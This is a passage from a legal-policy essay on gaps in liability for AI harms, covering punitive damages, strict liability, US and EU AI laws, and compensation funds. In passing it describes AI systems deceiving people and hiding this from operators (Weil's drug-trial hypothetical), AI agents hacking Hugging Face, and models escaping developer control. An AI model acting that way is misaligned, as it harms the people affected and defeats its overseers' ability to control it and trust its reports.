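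Lawsuits by individuals might still protect society indirectly, but Smuha doubts that they will do so reliably. Victims may not know that an AI system harmed them, may have lost too little to sue, or may have accepted the practice in return for something they wanted. Lund's *Collective Societal Risks* argues that European regulators face a similar problem. EU rules mostly address illegal conduct or clear harm to individuals, so they can miss the gradual effect of a lawful recommendation system on what millions of people read.

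In *Data Pollution*, Ben-Shahar (2018) compares the misuse of personal data to industrial pollution. After the 2016 US election, much of the debate about political groups' use of Facebook data was about users' privacy. Ben-Shahar points out that the users who saw misleading advertisements may have been satisfied with how they voted. If the advertisements changed the result, they harmed the whole electorate, including people who had never used Facebook. Better contracts between Facebook and its users wouldn't solve this, because neither side has much reason to protect everyone else.

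In *Privacy Harms*, Citron and Solove (2022) put more of the blame on judges. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court read the Privacy Act to cover only financial loss, so it rejected a pilot's claim for distress after one federal agency told another that he had HIV. They want courts to recognize more kinds of harm, including manipulation. They also argue that courts shouldn't require proof of harm when the main purpose of a suit is to deter violations, since regulators can't enforce the law alone. In one year, US regulators received 47,704 complaints under the law on unwanted calls and issued 23 citations.

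Their proposal would help most when a company has broken a rule but nobody can prove a large loss. It would help less with damage to shared information and political influence, because lawful AI products can cause that damage. Ben-Shahar's comparison explains those two harms better, but it doesn't explain loss of skill, which users suffer personally, often after choosing the convenience that caused it.

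Insurance has similar limits. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that private insurers cope best with simple risks whose victims are easy to identify, and worst with complex harms that develop slowly and affect many people.

### The case for leaving the gaps

Recognizing a harm also gives somebody the power to prevent it, and in some cases that power could do more damage than the harm. If a state could sue over unreliable information in general, its attorney general would have to decide which information was unreliable. Most attorneys general are elected, and they would be judging some information about themselves.

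US courts have been wary of giving governments this power. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, even though the defendant had lied. The justices in the majority worried about letting the government punish falsehoods that cause no specific harm. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content because the law violated the First Amendment.

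Compensating people for lost skills could restrict competition and personal choice. Drivers who rely on satellite navigation may get worse at reading maps, but few would want the right to sue over it. An accountant whose software saves her 200 hours a year may reasonably accept being slower without it. If the software's maker had to pay for her lost skill, the company might make the software less useful or charge her more.

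Political influence is even harder for a court to protect, because judges would need to decide how much of it each person should have. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), voters challenged electoral maps that politicians had drawn to favor their own party. The Supreme Court accepted that such maps can produce results that seem unjust, but held five to four that federal judges had no workable standard for deciding how much partisanship was too much. AI's effect on a voter's influence would be much harder to measure than a map's.

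A court that tried to prevent these harms could also block benefits that are just as hard to see. Ben-Shahar accepts that the benefits of personalized services may far exceed the harm from discrimination. If a judge stops a model that would have helped cure a disease, the patients who would have recovered can't sue either, and many of them may not be born yet.

### Which gaps look deliberate

The lack of legal protection for shared information looks deliberate. Judges have rejected general bans on falsehood while allowing narrower rules on fraud, defamation and false advertising. That reasoning is weaker when the harm doesn't come from what anyone says. For example, if a public forum closes because its users have moved to chatbots, that is a loss even if every chatbot answer is correct. But this is a form of displacement, which the law leaves uncovered to protect competition.

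The law also seems to leave out harms to people's economic and political influence deliberately, because courts have chosen to leave most questions about the distribution of power to politics. That approach depends on politics still working. The legal scholar John Hart Ely argued in 1980 that judges have the strongest reason to intervene when people in power block the normal ways of replacing them. If AI made governments less dependent on their citizens, voting would be a less reliable way for those citizens to get better laws. Courts can't do much about a gradual loss of influence, which is a reason for legislatures to act before it has gone far.

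The law's failure to cover loss of skill looks partly accidental. A surgeon who loses dexterity in a car crash can recover her lost earnings, so the law already compensates for lost skill when it follows a bodily injury. It has no comparable rule for skill that fades, perhaps because until recently few products did so much of a skilled person's work. There is a good reason not to compensate an adult who understood the trade-off, but it is much weaker for a child whose school chose the software or a doctor whose employer required it.

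The law's failure to cover exposure to catastrophic risk looks accidental. Courts normally have good reasons to make people wait until they are injured before they can sue. Most people exposed to asbestos never get cancer, and those who do can sue when they fall ill. Waiting makes much less sense if the victims will be dead and the company unable to pay. Criminal law shows that a free society can punish dangerous conduct before anyone gets hurt. But deciding which AI risks are large enough to justify legal action before an injury is still hard, and a wrong answer could stop useful research.

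The gap for people not yet born looks mostly accidental too, because it results from the requirement that a claimant exist. Courts have found ways around that requirement elsewhere. In disputes over family trusts, a judge can appoint someone to represent unborn descendants. In 2021, Germany's constitutional court held that the state must also protect the climate for future generations, although people who don't yet exist have no individual rights that anyone can enforce. But a trust's representative protects a defined sum of money for one family. A representative of everyone not yet born could object to almost any decision by living people, and would often have to guess what future people would want.

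## Changing liability rules to reach the missing harms

Even if courts recognized exposure to catastrophe as a harm, they might still do little to prevent catastrophes, because no company can pay for the worst outcomes. Suppose an AI developer is worth $500 billion and its model could cause $10 trillion in damage. The most the developer can lose is 5% of the damage, so it has a financial reason to treat the risk as a twentieth of its real size.

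The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause tend to take too little care. They also tend to buy too little insurance, because some of the losses it would cover would otherwise fall on their victims. After a disaster that killed everyone or shut down the courts, nobody could award damages.

### Collecting for a catastrophe in advance

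Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to make developers pay for such risks through smaller cases that reveal them. Courts would do this by adding punitive damages, which are money awarded on top of compensation to punish and deter. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives some participants and hides this from its operators. The drug makes the participants seriously ill. The developer would pay for their injuries, and also for the danger that a system with this flaw might have done something far worse.

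The punitive award should make the developer's expected payment equal the harm it should expect to cause. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, so the expected damage is $10 million. Suppose it also has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the same danger and leads to a successful suit. For the developer to expect to pay $10 million in punitive damages, the award in that suit must be $1 billion. In general, the award is N/p, where N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate and p is the chance of a case that a court can compensate.

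Weil's own example uses a simpler calculation. He assumes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected catastrophic harm is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages. But this makes the developer pay for the whole risk only if an accident of this kind was certain to happen. If its chance was 10%, the developer's expected payment was only $200 million, and the total award would have to be $20 billion to cover the whole risk.

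Weil's more detailed formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, divides the money among claimants:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

S is one claimant's punitive award, CP is that claimant's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected. If the accident with a 1% chance of happening would do $50 million of harm to a single claimant, CT is $500,000, CP/CT is 100, and the award is again $1 billion. Weil also suggests measuring CT by the harm the system has actually done, but the award would then be only $10 million, which doesn't charge the developer for the full risk.

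EP measures how much precautions against the claimant's injury also reduce the risk of the catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of the catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all the compensable harms. Without this adjustment, developers might prevent small, embarrassing accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil concedes this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

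### Who would estimate the odds

Jurors would have to choose between experts who disagree widely. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and another at one in 10,000, the award in the first example would be $1 billion or $100 billion. Weil suggests using tests of the model to estimate the chance that it could cause a particular disaster, and the chance that it would do so if it could. If these were 1% and one in 10,000, the chance of disaster by that route would be one in a million. Adding up the chances for all the routes that experts have thought of gives a minimum for the total risk. The jury would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it at the time of release.

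Weil doesn't expect jurors to get each case right. He told Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that developers respond to the payment they expect, so jurors' mistakes matter less if they aren't consistently too high or too low. He also argues that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of how large the risk is. That is true, but some policies need a much rougher estimate than others. A $1 million safety test that halves the risk is worth requiring on either expert's figures, whereas a jury has to choose an amount.

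### Constitutional limits on the award

US courts normally allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks claimants could rarely prove after an AI accident. State courts or legislatures could drop that requirement, but they would still be bound by the limits on punitive damages that the Supreme Court has found in the Constitution.

In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court struck down $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be lawful. In Weil's drug trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. At nine times the compensation, they would be $90 million, or 4.5% of the expected catastrophic harm.

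*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is an even more direct obstacle. The Court held that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people who aren't part of the case. In 1993 it had upheld punitive damages of 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage, but in *Philip Morris* it explained that this meant potential harm to the claimant. In the catastrophe Weil imagines, nearly all the victims would be people other than the claimant.

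A legislature might avoid these cases by setting the charge in a statute. The Court has been more lenient about sums set that way. In 1919 it upheld a $75 penalty against a railway that had overcharged a passenger by 66 cents. But a charge for the risk of a catastrophe would be far larger, and developers would certainly challenge it.

### Catastrophes without a smaller accident first

Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if smaller accidents are unlikely. In the first example, if the chance of a smaller accident were one in 100,000 instead of 1%, the award would have to be $1 trillion, twice what the developer is worth. The proposal would therefore work worst for a model that behaved well until it could do serious damage. Weil sees no strong reason to expect such a model, but nobody can rule it out.

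The award can also be too large even when smaller accidents are fairly common. At $10 million per death, killing 8 billion people would be a harm of $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of that is an expected harm of $80 billion. If the chance of a smaller accident were 1%, the award would have to be $8 trillion to cover that expected harm, and the developer would again be judgment-proof. Weil's proposal can make developers pay for some risks that ordinary damages miss, but it can't make them pay in full for a risk of human extinction, even a very small one.

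### Strict liability and the argument for negligence

Strict liability removes the need to prove wrongful conduct, and courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. They could treat the release of a powerful AI model the same way, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts rarely add to the list of such activities. Courts also usually decline to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects they have already sold.

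A legislature could settle the matter. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, has drafted a model state bill that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. The institute argues that they shouldn't have to, because only a few companies have access to the evidence.

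Weil supports strict liability for a different reason. A claimant who alleges carelessness normally has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, but there may be none, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. Strict liability would give developers a reason to look for new precautions. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can be careless in itself. In a 2014 case about a diet drug, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

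Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, even though they aren't paid for all the good they do. Suppose a medical feature earns its developer $10 million, gives the public another $50 million in benefits it can't charge for, and causes $20 million of harm. Society gains $40 million, but a strictly liable developer loses $10 million and removes the feature. Weil would subsidize the benefits. Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy for AI wouldn't save this feature, since the developer could remove the feature and keep the subsidy. The subsidy would have to depend on offering the feature, and few legislatures could design thousands of such precise subsidies.

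Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability gives a company too little reason to improve its safety if it couldn't pay for the damage it might cause. He imagines a company worth $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. The table shows the total cost of each of the company's options, including both the safety program and the expected damages.

| Safety program | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Total cost to the company under strict liability |
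|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic ($10 million) | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced ($50 million) | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive ($200 million) | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The company chooses the basic program, although the comprehensive one is best for society. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If it expects a court to accept the advanced program as reasonable, it will choose that program, because doing so costs it $50 million instead of $60 million. But if the court would accept only the comprehensive program, the company saves $140 million by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Negligence therefore improves on strict liability here only if reasonable care costs less than the company stands to lose.

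Strict liability looks more attractive for ordinary injuries, where the company can pay damages, especially if the victim never chose to use the system, because bystanders get none of the revenue and often little of the benefit.

### Bills in state legislatures and Congress

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (H 8052, 2026) would make a developer liable, even if it had been careful, when its AI system does something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. The developer could not argue that software has no state of mind. The cyclist whom Ana hit could use this rule, since a human pharmacist who didn't warn her about drowsiness would probably have been negligent. The rule could also cover some purely financial losses, such as money that an AI agent stole without its user intending it to.

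The bill has several exceptions. The developer isn't strictly liable if the user, or a company that modified the system, intended the harmful conduct or caused it through carelessness. This exception could be a problem in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was both the developer and the user of the agents. The developer also has a defense if the system met the standard of care for a person doing the same job. This defense would apply even to claims under existing law, so the bill could take away some claims that victims have now. In March 2026, a committee recommended holding the bill for further study, according to BillTrack50.

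A New York bill, A 8833, has a similar rule for models that cost over $100 million to train, but it covers only people who weren't using the system. BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) shows that the bill went to a committee in January 2026 and has not moved since. The Rhode Island bill's sponsors told the local news site What's Up Newp that an earlier version was meant for accidents that the user never intended.

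The AI LEAD Act, which US senators introduced in 2025, would let people sue developers under federal law for careless design, failure to warn, broken promises about a product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The product liability blog Drug & Device Law (2025) objects that the bill's findings seem to rest on chatbot suits in which no court had yet found a company liable. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) reports that a company that only deploys an AI system could ask a court to drop it from a suit if the developer is available and solvent. Without that condition, a victim could lose the only defendant able to pay.

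More proposals followed the Hugging Face hack. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill in the fall to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley, a Republican, disagrees with much of his party and the White House on this. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

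Some federal proposals could also weaken state law. A September draft would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws, possibly including bills like Rhode Island's (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A March draft, the Trump America AI Act, would also create a duty of care and override some state rules, but it would let states set stronger protections (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026).

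Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats are preparing new ones for January, when they take control of both chambers.

### Making sure that someone can pay

Compulsory insurance would help victims collect damages even if the company responsible is bankrupt. Weil would require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a model only if it found an insurer or had enough capital of its own. An insured developer would start paying for the risk as soon as it deployed the model, and its insurer would have a reason to check its safety work.

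The main limit is the amount of insurance available. Weil told Filan that policies tend to be capped at around $10 billion, which would cover roughly 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. If an insurer covers the first $10 billion of a one-in-a-million risk of $10 trillion in damage, it expects to pay $10,000, so the premium could be about that much plus the insurer's costs and profit. The expected damage is $10 million, a thousand times the expected payout. Much like the developer, the insurer then has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $10 trillion.

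One precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear power operators to carry insurance but caps their liability for an accident. Weil opposes this model for AI. The model may be a reasonable way to compensate victims of a technology that engineers know how to make safe, but a cap would remove the incentive to prevent the largest AI disasters.

Ordinary insurance also has gaps for more common AI injuries. Henson, in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, finds that standard business policies typically don't cover mental and emotional harm, and recommends specialized policies. These would help the families suing chatbot companies only if the company couldn't pay on its own. They might not cover Weil's punitive damages, because California and some other states don't let companies insure against those.

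Another way to get victims compensated is joint and several liability, which lets them collect the whole award from any one of the responsible parties. The California family with a $5 million loss could then collect all of it, not just $500,000, from the chatbot company that was 10% to blame. The company could try to recover the other $4.5 million from the killer. A bill the Future of Life Institute drafted would allow this for companies involved in supplying an advanced model. The rule helps victims but can be harsh on a company that played a small part.

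### Loosening the link between the company and the injury

Market-share liability helps a victim who can't tell which company caused her injury. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her. Sindell later developed a tumor but couldn't find out which of about 200 companies had made the pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it proved it hadn't made her mother's pills.

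Market-share liability could help the victim of an AI-written scam who doesn't know which model the scammer used. If three developers had 50%, 30% and 20% of the market and she lost $10,000, they would pay $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000. But DES pills followed one formula, whereas AI models have very different safeguards. The largest developer would pay the most even if its model refused nearly every request to write a scam. Courts have seldom extended *Sindell* to other products, and the difference in safeguards gives them a good reason not to extend it to AI.

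The case for market-share liability is stronger for models that anyone can download. A company that runs its model on its own computers can keep records of what users did with it, but there may be no such records for a downloaded model. Ramakrishnan points out that the need to prove causation can therefore reward a developer for choosing the riskier kind of release. Market-share liability would reduce that reward, although courts would need some measure of how widely people used each model.

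Proportional liability deals with uncertainty about whether the product caused the injury. If there were a one-in-six chance that a chatbot caused someone's injury, the company would pay that person a sixth of the loss. Courts already do something similar in some medical cases. In 2008 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed damages for a man who had lost a 37.5% chance of survival because his doctor missed his cancer. With AI injuries, the company's total payments would roughly match the harm it caused, but the real victims would receive too little and some people whom the chatbot never harmed would be paid. The rule also requires reliable studies of users, and companies may own most of the data.

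### Paying for a risk, or without proof of loss

Some states relax the requirement of a recognized loss by making companies pay for medical checks. After a plane carrying Vietnamese orphans crashed near Saigon in 1975, a federal appeals court upheld an order making the plane's manufacturer, Lockheed, pay to test the survivors for brain damage. By the same reasoning, a company might recover the cost of checking its network after an AI agent tried to enter it, even if the check found nothing. A school might ask for the cost of testing students whose skills an AI tutor had probably weakened. Both would be new uses of a rule that many states don't accept even for poisons.

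Courts could also award damages for the risk itself, such as the $3 a year per person in the example of a possible outbreak, without waiting for a smaller accident. That would solve the main problem with Weil's proposal, but the litigation would be absurdly expensive because over 300 million people would each have a claim. Federal courts couldn't hear those claims for money after *TransUnion*, and the victims of an actual disaster would still need far more compensation. A government could collect the same total, $1 billion a year, much more cheaply through a tax or fee.

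Fixed statutory damages avoid arguments about how much a victim lost. Since January 2026, a person injured by an unlawful companion chatbot in California has been able to claim at least $1,000 per violation. Illinois went further with its biometric data law. In 2019 the state's supreme court let the family of a 14-year-old sue an amusement park for taking his thumbprint without proper consent, even though they alleged no further harm. After companies faced potentially enormous damages, the legislature limited each person in 2024 to one award for repeated violations of the same kind.

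A legislature could use the same method to protect schoolchildren's skills, for example by setting a payment for each child whose school used a tutoring system without required tests. But the method needs a clear rule that a company can break, and it is hard to write such a rule against making public information slightly less reliable.

### The case for less liability

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI policy researcher Dean Ball proposes that private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, supervise developers that opt in and certify those that meet a high standard of care. In return, a certified developer couldn't face a tort suit over a customer's misuse of its models, but it would still have to obey consumer-protection and civil rights laws.

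Ball thinks a single regulator would adapt too slowly, so he would have several private bodies compete to find better methods. They might check how developers monitor users for illegal requests or test models for hidden weaknesses. They could also let developers share safety information when competition law might otherwise discourage it. Steptoe (2026) lists Virginia legislation on a similar idea, "independent verification organizations".

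These bodies could also make certification easy in order to compete for developers. Ball includes safeguards against this, and the government could refuse to authorize a lax body. The larger drawback is that victims would have weaker claims. For example, the widow of a man killed in the Florida State shooting would probably lose much of her claim if OpenAI had been certified, because the gunman misused ChatGPT.

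Ball's bargain makes more sense for catastrophes than for shootings. Liability does little to deter a disaster the developer could never pay for, so the public may lose little by giving it up in return for effective checks. For a shooting or a theft, liability works reasonably well and compensates the victim. A legislature could protect developers only from damages above what they can pay or insure, though they might then see less reason to join.

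In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) opposes most new legislation for AI. He argues that lawmakers have often overreacted to inventions, that large companies tend to shape the resulting rules in their own favor, and that judges can adapt general principles as cases arise. The Rhode Island bill supports his warning, because it is meant to help victims but its defenses could also shield developers. But judges can't adapt the law if nobody can bring a case, and the general principles themselves prevent trucking companies from suing over money they lose in an AI outage.

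### Harms beyond the reach of every change

Liability rules are also hard to enforce across borders. A foreign developer with no assets in the United States can ignore an American judgment, and strict rules may encourage developers to move abroad. Governments often have legal immunity, and officials who use AI respond more to politics than to damages anyway. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts both points and suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments.

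He also accepts that some chains of events are too long for liability to cover. Suppose a developer publishes details of its model, a rival uses them to catch up, and a third company then rushes out an unsafe system that injures people. The first developer contributed to the injuries, but no court would make it pay. Joint and several liability wouldn't help, because it applies only to companies that are already liable.

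The changes would do little for people not yet born. A jury could in theory include future generations when it estimated the cost of extinction, which would count their interests without requiring them to sue. But the award for the 8 billion people alive today would already exceed what a developer could pay, so including more victims would not increase the developer's incentive to take precautions.

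Changes to liability rules could partly cover the loss of skill if a legislature set rules for schools and employers. They could not cover the decline of shared information or the loss of political influence, because many individually harmless uses of a lawful product can cause these without any particular accident, defect or broken rule.

None of the proposals covers displacement, either. Strict liability would help Daniel, the pharmacist, if a chatbot injured him, but the law has never treated losing customers to a cheaper service as an accident. Insurance can pay only what someone owes, and the chatbot's company owes him nothing. A legislature could make it unlawful to take customers with better software and award people like him a fixed sum, but that would outlaw the competition that makes the chatbot useful. He and the young people nobody hired need help that doesn't depend on finding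 a wrongdoer.

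## Rules, funds and taxes that need no lawsuit

Regulators can act on a dangerous AI model before it harms anyone, just as a health inspector can close a dirty kitchen before a customer falls ill. A fund can pay people like Daniel without a finding that anyone did wrong. But a legislature must still decide which harms these rules and funds cover, and the first American laws on advanced AI deal mainly with sudden disasters.

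### How the laws define the harm

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most advanced models since January 2026. The larger ones must publish and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025 and rewrote it in March 2026. The EU's AI Act uses the terms "serious incident" and "systemic risk".

The table relies on the copy of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) for the original New York bill, and on the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) for the final version.

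| Law and term | Deaths or serious injuries | Money | Must it be one event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in property | Yes |
| New York, 2025: critical harm | 100 or more | At least $1 billion in "rights in money or property" | No |
| New York, final: catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in property | Yes |
| EU: serious incident | One | "Serious harm", no fixed sum | Yes |
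| EU: systemic risk | No threshold | No threshold | No |

The American laws require more than a certain number of victims. Under SB 53, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a popular chatbot gives bad medical advice that kills 2,000 people a year, one at a time. SB 53 doesn't treat this as a catastrophe, because no single incident kills more than 50 people and bad advice isn't on the list. New York's first version might have covered it, because that version added up harm from separate incidents and its list included unsupervised conduct that would be a crime of recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it.

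The wording also affects which financial losses are covered. Suppose AI agents steal $200 from each of 10 million people over a year, or $2 billion in total. New York's first version and an earlier draft of SB 53 would probably have covered the thefts. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* explains that the SB 53 draft included harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Under the final laws, an official would have to argue that 10 million thefts were one incident. SB 53 also excludes falls in a company's share price, and lost wages probably don't count as property either.

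The EU's definition of a serious incident has a much lower threshold. One death is enough, and so is a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, even if the AI system caused it only indirectly. But the definition requires an incident or a malfunction, so it leaves out a gradual loss of skill. DLA Piper (2025) notes that businesses have criticized many of the definition's terms as vague.

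Only "systemic risk" clearly extends to gradual harm. It includes foreseeable damage to "society as a whole", and the EU AI Act's *Recital 110* adds effects on democratic processes and the spread of false content. In practice, the developers that must reduce these risks focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, because the code of practice that most leading Western developers signed in 2025 singles out these four. Of these, only manipulation comes close to covering damage to shared information.

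### What developers must report

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it finds an imminent danger to life. New York will allow 72 hours for ordinary reports. Officials who receive reports from every developer could notice a pattern that no single victim would see.

But the definition leaves out many useful warnings. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and the hack of Hugging Face did neither. OpenAI would have had to report the hack only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around the company's controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The first version of New York's law fit the hack better, because it covered a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm.

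The reports may not help victims much. California exempts them from its public records law, and the state's annual summaries, due from 2027, will contain only anonymized information. Neither version of New York's law lets a victim sue over a violation.

Critics often object that the industry helps write rules like these. The first version of New York's law would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Technology companies lobbied against it, and the governor negotiated changes with lawmakers. The final law relies on published plans and reports, and the maximum penalty is $3 million. That is about 0.6% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold for having to publish a plan.

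Illinois passed a law in July 2026 modeled on those of California and New York, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). The law goes further than those two by requiring the larger developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028 (Latham & Watkins). But each developer will hire its own auditor, who may hesitate to upset a client.

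### What applies in December 2026

SB 53 is in force, while the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. In Europe, the duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the EU has been able to fine their developers since August 2026.

The EU has postponed much of the rest. Its rules for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the main ones to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and a heavier burden on companies than expected. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the duty to report serious incidents still starts in August 2026. But it applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so it can have little effect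 until the rules that define those systems apply.

The same regulation adds a ban, in force since December 2, 2026, on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company can violate the ban without intending such images if it could have foreseen them and lacked reasonable safeguards. The ban fits what users did with Grok better than most of the older torts do. But fines from the EU's AI Office go into the EU's budget, not to the people in the images.

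In December 2025, President Trump ordered the US Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC is right about the president, but an agency can sometimes override state law, though only if Congress has given it the power to do so.

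Congress could override the state laws itself. A draft by a House Republican and a House Democrat would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but Congress has not passed it. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will outlast the midterm elections, although the new Congress could add a federal standard.

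### Two funds that pay without proof of fault

Regulators can prevent harm, but they rarely compensate anyone. One program that does is the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market and threatening the supply of vaccines. Buyers finance it through a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a dose against measles, mumps and rubella is taxed $2.25.

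An official table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination each must appear. A person whose injury matches the table doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it. Other claimants must show causation much as they would in an ordinary court, but no claimant has to prove carelessness. The program pays medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, or $250,000 for a death. It has paid more than $5 billion to roughly 12,000 people since 1988, and has rejected about as many claims.

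The standard of proof greatly affects how many claims a program pays. A separate federal program for vaccines and medicines used in emergencies requires much stronger scientific evidence. By mid-2025 it had received about 14,000 claims related to Covid-19 and had paid only a few dozen.

The Price-Anderson Act covers nuclear accidents and spreads the cost among the companies that run reactors. Each site with a large reactor must have $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays up to about $158 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Anyone outside the plant who suffers injury or property damage can claim, but the operators owe nothing beyond that total. In an accident the government declares extraordinary, operators can't defend themselves by arguing that they were careful.

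The government has never made that declaration, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The insurers paid about $71 million over that accident, including legal costs. They quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Many of those people had suffered a pure economic loss, so an ordinary court might have given them nothing. About 2,000 residents also claimed that the accident had made them ill, but their claims failed because they couldn't prove that radiation had caused their illnesses.

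### What an AI fund would have to decide

A fund could help the 1,200 chatbot users who fell ill, each of whom has a one-in-six chance that the chatbot caused the illness. If each illness costs $60,000, the fund could pay every user in full for $72 million, or pay each a sixth, as under proportional liability, for $12 million. If the chatbot had 50 million subscribers, a levy of 24 cents each would cover the $12 million.

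A flat levy's serious weakness is that it pays for injuries without preventing them. A company that made its chatbot safer would still owe 24 cents per subscriber. The fund could instead charge more to companies whose products injured more people, as insurers do with employers whose workers often get hurt. But companies would have a reason to report fewer incidents if the charge depended on their own reports.

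The legislature would also have to decide whether people who accept money from the fund can still sue. Vaccine makers are largely protected from lawsuits because injured people must go to the program first, and in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled out claims that a vaccine's design was defective. This protection is reasonable because regulators test vaccines before anyone can sell them. No American agency approves chatbots, so giving their makers the same protection would remove one reason to be careful without replacing it.

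The nuclear model fits AI imperfectly. Most of its $16 billion would come from the owners of more than 90 reactors, but only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI. Five developers paying $158 million each would raise only $790 million. Even $16 billion would cover less than 0.2% of the damage from a $10 trillion catastrophe.

### Payments to creators and publishers

A levy could pay people who lose income to AI that competes with them lawfully. In December 2025, a committee set up by India's government proposed a compulsory license for AI training. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, and authors couldn't refuse. In return, developers would pay a share of their worldwide revenue from the resulting AI, at a rate set by a government-appointed body. A single organization would collect the money and distribute it to creators through their associations. Nasscom,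 which represents India's technology industry, dissented because it wanted to let developers train on such works without paying.

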